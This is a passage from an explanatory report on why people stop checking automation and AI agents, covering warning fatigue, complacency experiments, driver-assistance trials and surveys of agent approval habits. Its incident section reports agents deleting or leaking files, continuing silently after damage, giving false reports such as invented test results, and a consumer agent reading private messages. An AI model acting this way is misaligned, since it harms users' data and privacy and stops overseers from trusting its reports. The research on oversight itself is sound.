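Other browsers have adopted similar designs. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a new Firefox warning with a plain heading about a potential security risk, a paragraph on what the user can do, and an "Advanced" button for details. Mozilla wanted users to understand the situation and to avoid the site, especially if they did not understand it.

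Browsers also have to limit how often they repeat a warning. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt found that eight major browsers followed four different rules for how long to remember a user's decision to continue past a warning. Asking again about a false alarm makes the browser seem less trustworthy without making the user safer. But if the browser remembers the decision for too long, it could fail to warn about a later attack on the same site.

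In 2020, Firefox added a mode that tries to encrypt every connection and warns the user when a site does not support encryption. Chrome and Edge added similar modes in 2021. Google announced in 2025 that Chrome would turn this on by default for public sites from October 2026. The change protects more connections, but it can also give people another warning to dismiss for each otherwise harmless site that lacks encryption.

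### When ignoring warnings makes sense

Herley argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people are often right to reject security advice, because following it takes time every day, while the attacks it prevents are rare. In his example, an attack affects 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time. Even advice that prevented the attack completely would waste more time than it saved if following it took each user more than about one second a day.

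The argument is particularly strong for certificate warnings, because real attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that criminals intercept one connection in a million, and that the browser warns about every attack but also about one safe connection in 1,000. Heeding a false alarm costs the user $2 in time and inconvenience, and ignoring a real attack costs $500. The table shows the results over ten million connections, for this browser and for one that makes a twentieth as many false alarms.

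| | One false alarm per 1,000 safe connections | One per 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real attacks | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 500 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 0.1% | 2% |
| Cost of heeding the false alarms | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Losses avoided by heeding the real ones | $5,000 | $5,000 |

People who ignore every warning from the less accurate browser are $15,000 better off in total than people who heed them all. Ignoring every warning from the more accurate browser leaves them $4,000 worse off, although 98% of its warnings are still false. With these costs, heeding warnings saves money overall if at least about one in 250 is correct.

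False alarms were common when Herley was writing. Sunshine and colleagues found that a fifth of the 1,000 most popular encrypted sites triggered a certificate warning because of mistakes in their setup.

In Akhawe and Felt's data, Firefox users heeded over 90% of the warnings about phishing and malicious software. That contradicts the stereotype that users don't care about security, but it fits Herley's reasoning, since those warnings were nearly always right and heeding them was worthwhile.

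Other results are harder to explain as people weighing benefits against drawbacks. Chrome's new layout nearly doubled the share of certificate warnings that people heeded, without making the warnings more accurate. The students with the app store had clear instructions and something to lose, yet they became less careful much faster when the requests always looked the same. And people who override a reliable warning because they know the site misunderstand the risk. Ignoring warnings can be sensible on average even if people have not worked out when to ignore them.

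### What makes a warning teach vigilance

Even a fairly accurate warning can seem useless to the people it protects, because their experience gives them biased evidence about it. People who ignore a false alarm see that everything is fine, while those who heed a correct warning usually never find out that they avoided any harm. If they ignore a correct warning, they may never connect the resulting harm with it.

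People are more likely to stay vigilant if a warning is rare, usually correct and easy to distinguish from routine messages. It also helps if the safe choice is obvious and lets them finish what they were doing. Telling people afterwards that a site they avoided was dangerous might correct the bias in their experience, but none of these studies tested that. Changing a warning's appearance helps keep people's attention for at least a few weeks, but it cannot make up for a warning that is nearly always wrong.

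Approval prompts for agents can easily have several of these problems at once. If the bus driver's agent asks for approval before each of five daily tasks, he will see as many prompts in two weeks as the students saw in three weeks. The rare prompt he should refuse will probably look just like the others.

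## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

Approval prompts at least remind users to check what the software is doing. Much delegated software runs without them, so users have to decide when to check it, if at all. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since at least the 1980s, first with pilots and plant operators and more recently with drivers of cars that can steer themselves.

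### Complacency, bias and limited attention

Besides complacency, which means checking too little, researchers study automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own look at the evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. The bus driver makes an omission error if he misses a rent payment because his agent didn't remind him, and a commission error if he approves a payment to a fraudster because the agent suggested it.

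Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. People can attend to only a few things at once. They have to keep attending to a task they do by hand, because it soon goes wrong otherwise. An automated task keeps running without their attention, so they can neglect it for a long time before anything happens. Once software has supplied an answer, looking for evidence against it takes effort that they could spend on something else.

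### Complacency within half an hour

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people monitor software less well when its reliability is constant. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, steering with a joystick and managing the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, and switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

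Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give a more detailed account of an experiment of the same design, with 24 adults. The software watched four gauges, which developed 16 faults every ten minutes. It caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability. When it caught a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared on its own.

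The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. In the first ten minutes, people whose software varied in reliability did not differ significantly from people whose software had constant reliability. In each of the 11 blocks that followed, the varying-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. That group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low.

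The software missed an average of 4.5 faults per block in both groups, so the varying group did not have more failures to notice. Its members also steered no worse and did not neglect the fuel. The researchers suggest that people quickly form a fixed opinion of a system that always behaves the same way, and then stop questioning it.

In the 1993 study, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. People who delegate a task to an agent almost always have other things to do, because they usually delegate to free up time.

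The software in these experiments missed between an eighth and nearly half of all faults, far more than most people would tolerate from an agent that can use their bank card. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could also cause trouble with software that is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test this. People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect and gives some reason to expect the same trouble with highly reliable software.

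### What practice and expertise can change

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second person checking the agent's work may therefore add less protection than expected, particularly if each person assumes the other has checked it.

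Practice can still help if it includes changes in reliability. The people whose automation varied in reliability had no more practice than the others, but they became good at catching failures within about 40 minutes. People who spend more hours with software that behaves the same way every day probably learn how to use it without learning to check it.

### The first failure

People often miss the first failure after a long reliable run but catch more of the later ones. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. After 500 successful tasks, a user has little reason to look for mistakes and may not know what one would look like. Noticing a failure gives them a reason to check and an example of what to look for. In the Beta model of trust, one failure after 500 successes lowers trust by only about 0.2 percentage points, but it doubles the estimated failure rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, which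 also doubles the expected benefit of a check.

The 1992 experiment partly tested how people recover. For the last 20 minutes, the software caught no faults. People whose software had been constantly reliable then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than people whose software had varied in reliability. The constant-reliability group had already seen scattered failures, so this was not strictly their first.

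The recovery may have been incomplete partly because participants got feedback only when they caught a fault. If they missed one, the pointer returned to normal and they could easily believe nothing had happened. The same applies to an agent's silent failures, because a user who never notices the first mistake is no better prepared for the next.

Riley's experiments with pilots showed that noticing a failure doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. The size of the first-failure effect is hard to measure, because each participant can experience a first failure only once.

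According to a NASA lecture, automating more of a task increases both the benefits when the automation works and the problems when it fails. People who leave more of the work to the system tend to know less about what is going on when they have to step in.

### What drivers do over a month

Cars provide some of the best evidence on ordinary people outside the laboratory. Partial driving automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Drivers have a strong incentive to do so, since a mistake by the system could kill them.

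For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied ten volunteers who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. At first, drivers did this about as often with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to be disengaged while using it as they had been at the start, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. Drivers were no more disengaged when using cruise control that managed only speed and distance than when driving by hand.

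*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) expanded the study to 29 drivers in three groups, the first from the original trial. A journal version followed in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on distracting activities that used their eyes and hands, such as eating or holding a phone.

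| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| By hand, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more than three times as distracted with it by the second half of the month. But these increases are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% distraction rate amounts to about nine minutes across ten people. Eating a few meals while driving could account for most of that. Group A's increase in overall distraction was not statistically significant.

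Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. By the end of the second week, its members had used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each, compared with 10 to 15 minutes in the other groups. If complacency depends on hours of use rather than weeks of ownership, they may have become complacent within days. But they also drove more on highways, had newer software and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, so the study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

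Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first. If so, automation changes when drivers are distracted as well as adding to their distraction.

A study by the AAA Foundation (2023), an American road safety charity, found that drivers paid significantly less attention after six weeks of using partial automation, at least on undemanding roads. In everyday driving, people used the system more than 70% of the time, a share that stayed fairly steady over six to eight weeks. They used it less when driving was more demanding.

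Some drivers may pay too little attention because they misunderstand their role. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review published by the British government, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what the systems could do.

### Learning the alarm instead of the road

Many cars try to counter complacency by reminding drivers to pay attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla. Autopilot used a sensor to check for steering wheel movement as a sign that the driver was holding the wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a silent reminder, then sounded increasingly insistent alarms, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of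 Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), drivers triggered 3,858 alerts in just over 12,000 miles, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%, so a reminder was about 70% less likely to escalate by the fourth week. Around the time of the alerts, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel.

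People quickly learned how to stop the alarm. The reminder gave them frequent, immediate feedback about the steering wheel but almost none about whether they were watching the road well enough. About half of the alerts appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which may have encouraged people to treat them as a nuisance.

Only 14 drivers took part, 12 of them men, and one person caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers analysed behaviour only around the alerts, so they can't say how distracted people were the rest of the time. Tesla also updated the software repeatedly during the study.

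### Training with deliberate failures

If complacency comes from seeing too few failures, trainers could stage some. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Software raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the cause. During training, one group saw the software miss faults, while the other was only told that it might fail.

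People who had experienced missed faults learned to watch more closely for problems that raised no alarm, and they made fewer omission errors. But they checked the software's diagnoses no more carefully than other participants did, and were no less likely to follow a wrong one. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect on commission errors, but it gives no reason to expect that one bad experience makes people more careful in general.

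Training people to catch one kind of agent error may not prepare them for another. A user who has practised with an agent that forgets appointments may start checking the calendar but still approve a payment to the wrong account.

Checking more often doesn't guarantee that people find the errors, either. The share of errors they catch is the share of cases they check multiplied by the share of errors they recognise when they check. If training doubles checking from 30% to 60% of cases, but people recognise only half of the errors in the cases they check, they will still miss 70% of all errors.

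*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes several ways people end up following wrong advice. Some don't check all the relevant information. Others look at information that contradicts the software but discount it or don't take it in. Training can make people open the right screen more often, but that solves only the first problem.

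### When checking less is sensible

Checking takes time, so people should check a reliable system less than an unreliable one. Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiment with Lee, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure is not enough to show complacency. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures.

A check is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

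expected saving = chance of a failure × chance that the check catches it × loss prevented

Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, a check catches 80% of failures in time to prevent the whole loss, and each check takes 30 cents' worth of the user's time.

| Task | Loss from a failure | Expected saving per check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a reminder | $5 | 0.4 cents | No |
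| Booking a flight | $400 | 32 cents | Barely |
| Making a bank transfer | $3,000 | $2.40 | Yes |

Someone who checks every transfer and ignores the reminders is using their time well, but ignoring the transfers too is complacent, even if none has gone wrong yet.

To tell complacency from sensible sampling, researchers would have to work out how often a person should check and compare that with how often they do. They could then change the software's reliability or the stakes and see whether people adjust. Counting missed failures isn't enough, because a person who checks at a sensible rate can still miss some. In the flight simulation, each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at each gauge every 20 seconds would catch only about half of the faults the software missed. Checking that often might be reasonable for someone told to concentrate on two other tasks.

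One result from the 1992 experiment counts against the idea that people were sampling sensibly. Among people whose software had constant reliability, the group with the worse software had seven failures to catch in each block, and the other group had two. Sensible samplers would have looked more often when failures were more common, but the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. Each group had only a few people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

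The varying group's better performance is easier to reconcile with sensible sampling, because people learn more from each check about software's current reliability when that reliability keeps changing.

The evidence from driving is also mixed. Drivers in the AAA Foundation study relaxed on easy roads and used automation less in difficult conditions, which may be a sensible way to ration attention. The Tesla drivers seem to have timed at least some of their attention to the alarm, which is a poor predictor of the car's mistakes.

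Even people whose spot checks are sensible given their own estimates of the risk can check too little, because personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures. They lack information about how often the system fails and how badly, so telling them to be less lazy would not address the problem.

### When the user is not watching

Supervising a car is in some ways easier than supervising an agent, because the driver can see the road and will usually notice within seconds if the car drifts out of its lane. An agent that holds someone's credentials can work while that person is asleep or out. To check its work, the user has to remember to look later and reconstruct what happened, sometimes from the agent's own summary.

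Checking later lets the user work without distractions and start with the riskiest tasks, but it often comes too late to prevent the whole loss. If the user can recover only a fifth of a mistaken $3,000 transfer, the expected saving from a check falls from $2.40 before the money leaves the account to 48 cents afterward.

Users also have a harder time knowing where to look for an agent's mistakes. A driver has one road to watch, but an agent with access to an inbox can make mistakes unrelated to its task. The bus driver may carefully check the flight to Lisbon and never think to open his sent messages, which would show that the agent had also cancelled his dental appointment.

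## How people supervise agents that hold their accounts

Most research on how people supervise AI agents concerns programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of a sample of almost a million agent actions. No other field made up more than a few percent. Programmers can usually test an agent's work and undo it, but ordinary users can't take back an email their agent has sent. A few small experiments have used more everyday tasks, and accident reports help show which mistakes users notice.

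### What the user sees during one task

Suppose the driver asks his agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under $200 and to tell his daughter when he lands.

| Step | What the agent does | What the driver sees | What he probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access | Connects to his email and debit card | A login page and a list of permissions | How much of his inbox the agent will read |
| Plan | Chooses which sites to search and in what order | A short plan, or nothing | The options it ruled out |
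| Act | Searches, opens emails, fills in forms | Pages flicking past, or a progress message | Most individual actions, and any instructions hidden in a page or email |
| Ask | Requests approval to pay | An airline, a date and a price | Boxes it left ticked along the way, such as consent to marketing |
| Report back | Writes a summary | A message that the flight is booked | Anything the summary leaves out |

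*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an agent. An AI model generates an action. A program around the model decides whether to ask the user, carries out the action and passes the result back to the model, which generates the next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

Users mostly set the goal and leave the agent to decide how to reach it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions.

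If the driver's agent worked the same way and asked before every action, he would get 50 approval prompts a day from five tasks. In a day and a half, he would see as many prompts as the students with the app store saw in three weeks.

An approval prompt also describes an action but may not show its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the driver may approve a $180 payment without seeing what personal details the agent typed into the form.

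### What changes with experience

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically 45 seconds.

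Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to step in. Experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned what deserves attention. Another possible explanation is that habituation and a run of successes have made experienced users complacent, so they check less often and catch fewer problems.

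The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Suppose that every session has the same number of turns and that all users, however experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they use auto-approval. Increasing the share of sessions with auto-approval from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, as Anthropic observed, without anyone getting better at spotting trouble.

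Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that auto-approval may have grown partly because people changed a cautious default. People who disliked the agent may also have given up long before 750 sessions. Anthropic sells Claude Code and argues in the study against rules that would require people to approve every action, so it has an interest in concluding that users learn to supervise the agent with experience.

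Claude Code users approve 93% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That figure doesn't show whether they refuse the right ones. To tell skill from complacency, researchers would have to know which actions were bad, then compare how well new and experienced users distinguish them from good ones (their sensitivity, or d′).

### Careful about the work, careless about the actions

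An agent can write flawless code and still read a file of passwords in the process. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how closely they check an agent's code and its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

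Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not make up for it with more safeguards. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

Developers who knew about the dangers were no more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because people who approve actions freely may, for example, run into more trouble.

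Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that both explanations of Anthropic's data could be right. Asked why they step in, 65% of developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. People may become skilled at steering an agent towards the result they want while becoming complacent about what else it does on the way.

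For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had grown less careful with permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default.

Most respondents (77%) looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% looked harder at requests they didn't expect. Focusing on these requests is sensible, but it can miss leaks. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, yet an agent that can read a password may also be able to reveal it.

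Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own habits, which are probably too favorable. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, most of them because people had finished suspiciously fast.

### Confidence despite missed errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic test in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the test but broke a written requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

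Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. They were almost as confident that the code met every requirement when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few participants skipped checking altogether. In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows how far people got with the silent defects.

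| Stage reached | Attempts (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, one of them by reading the code. They most often missed defects because they used checks that were unlikely to find them, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, people saw the evidence but misread it.

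Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three tasks. Their confidence barely changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from participants realising that the study contained traps.

A visible failure had a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success may be enough to make people relax.

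People who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding the defects than people who did so less often. Success rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. This suggests that people need to understand the work itself to supervise an agent well, and that experience with agents is a poor substitute for that understanding.

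Anthropic's larger dataset shows the same pattern. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate skill or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The user's profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

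The comparison is partly circular, because the AI that rated users' skill looked at signs such as whether they corrected the agent. Still, it is mildly encouraging for people without technical training, who often know a lot about their own affairs. The driver will notice if his agent books the wrong weekend, but he is much less likely to notice if it gives a travel site access to his contacts.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

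Many shopping and booking sites use dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 adults on 16 web tasks, each containing a different dark pattern. Participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it at work. They could pause the video, let it play to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

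Participants supervising an agent avoided ten of the patterns more often than participants working alone. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided a harmful default setting, compared with 33% of those working alone. Everyone avoided four patterns in both conditions. Supervisors did worse on the other two, including forced registration, which 25% of them avoided, compared with 40% of those working alone. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

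Even so, supervisors noticed slightly less of the manipulation. They reported seeing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One participant accepted its choice of bin bags, then later looked at the site again and realised they might be too small.

People avoided more dark patterns while noticing fewer, partly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Ending the task protects people but leaves it undone, and it is closer to a change in response bias (c) than to better discernment. The choice of agent may also have contributed, since Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested.

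Supervision was easier than it would be at home because participants had nothing else to do during the recordings. People in the flight simulation also monitored automation well when that was their only task. But the participants in the recordings had no money at stake, and several found it hard to follow the agent's written plan and its rapid actions at the same time.

### When the agent sends the email

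In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how trust varies between everyday tasks. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. They had all used chatbots but had little experience with agents. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
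|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 named this as a risk or worry, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that users accept the quality of the agent's work but regret that it acted without their authorisation. Some students had a milder version during the scheduling task, where eight were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for.

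The agent arguably had permission to send the email, since the task was to draft and send it. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought the agent should have paused for a review. People may give an instruction expecting a chance to reconsider, as they would have if they were writing the email themselves.

The researchers also can't fully separate regret from disappointment with the result, because the email task had the lowest success rating of the five. They inferred regret from written comments rather than asking participants to rate it.

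Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. Students were comfortable with the assignment check although a mistake could have affected their grade. But the agent only identified the right file and left students to submit it, so the tasks differed in several ways.

The students' ratings show that they trusted some of the agent's functions more than others, a pattern Lee and See called functional specificity. The study did not measure how reliable the agent was at each task, so it does not show whether this trust was calibrated. Biswas and colleagues had earlier found that people carry beliefs about an AI's competence from one task to the next. The two findings are compatible if people form a general impression of an agent's ability but still want control over particular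 actions.

### Which damage users notice

The students knew about the email because they were watching the agent. To study what happens outside the laboratory, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports included confirmed accidents, attacks that researchers had demonstrated and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In the accidents and attacks, agents overwrote files, deleted them or leaked secrets, and 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

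In the reports with enough information to tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. These figures almost certainly overstate how often people notice, because someone who never discovers a problem can't report it. Security researchers supplied the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved stolen credentials.

Users could not rely on the agent to tell them when something had gone wrong. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false report, such as invented test results. One agent reported no problems just after erasing a file. Users also often noticed the harm too late, and in 40% of the cases with known outcomes they could not fully recover from it.

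Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports (about 28%), and in 31 of the 290 the prompt did not tell them enough to make an informed decision. Claude Code users choose automatic approval in roughly 20% to 40% of sessions, so a similar share of accidents would be unsurprising even if it had no effect on risk. The 28% figure therefore does not show that automatic approval is more dangerous, and the products and periods differ too much for a proper comparison.

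Consumer agents have had accidents too. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), which cites internal company posts, Muse accessed encrypted personal messages, made up information about purchases and sent users chats that seemed meant for other people.

Users would have had very different chances of noticing these problems:

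- **Misdirected chats.** The person who received someone else's chat could see that something was wrong. The person it was meant for might only notice that a reply was missing, and could not tell who had read it.
- **Invented purchase details.** Users could catch these by checking a receipt or bank statement, but many people use an agent to avoid doing that. A plausible delivery date would be harder to catch than a purchase they had never made.
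- **Reading private messages.** This could be a completely silent failure. Encryption protects messages on their way between devices, but not from software that can read them once they arrive. Unless the agent mentioned a message or the app kept a visible record, the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

Some Meta employees were unnerved and voiced concern that Muse could be mixing up conversations between accounts. Unlike ordinary users, they could compare incidents in internal posts. A customer who received one stray chat would have struggled to tell a passing glitch from a fault that was also exposing their own messages.

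### What people say and what they allow

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents said they would never let an agent access their email or other personal information, and 62% ruled out access to sensitive data. Yet people had downloaded Muse more than ten million times by mid-November.

Those figures don't show that people ignore their own principles, because the survey respondents and Muse's users are different groups. The respondents were software practitioners thinking about the agents they use at work, which rarely need a personal inbox. A download of Muse also doesn't show which accounts someone connected.

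Better evidence comes from asking the same people about their worries and their habits. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets such as passwords, but 21% often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. More concerned developers were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their instructions, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

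Users' reluctance can also depend on safeguards. The Virginia Tech students were hesitant to use OpenClaw with their real accounts, rating their agreement at 3.85 out of 5, but they gave 4.45 to the statement that they would use it in future with the right safeguards. None of them ruled out using it. The experiment used a test email account and made-up documents, so it could not show what they would do with their own.

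Surveys by companies that sell agents or security software call for extra caution. Companies that sell agents benefit when people report high trust, security companies benefit when people are alarmed, and both can choose which results to publish. Usage records don't rely on people to describe their own habits accurately, but the company that holds the records still decides what to release.

Even a complete record of the permissions people grant would not show how much access they wanted to give. If connecting an email account gives the agent either the whole inbox or nothing, someone who wants help with one flight has to expose years of emails from their bank and doctor.

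## Whether learning can keep pace with agents that keep changing

A user's estimate of an agent improves with each task whose outcome they can see, but some of that evidence becomes less relevant whenever the agent changes. Learning keeps pace only if users gather new evidence faster than the old evidence goes out of date. The students who judged a ship classifier never fully caught up with its changes in reliability, even though they saw the correct answer every time.

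### What changes, and how fast

The model behind an agent can change without the user doing anything. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By the following June, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues had tested it and four successors for *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), so OpenAI had released a new version at least every two and a half months on average. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Meta had already released two models that year when it launched Muse in September.

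An agent's reliability also depends on the program around the model. When Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on rerunning the code behind scientific papers, it solved 95% of the tasks inside one program and 51% of the same tasks inside another. A company could therefore greatly change an agent's reliability without changing the model.

The tasks that agents can handle are also getting longer. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that pace, it grows 1.8-fold in 90 days and about 45-fold in 600 days.

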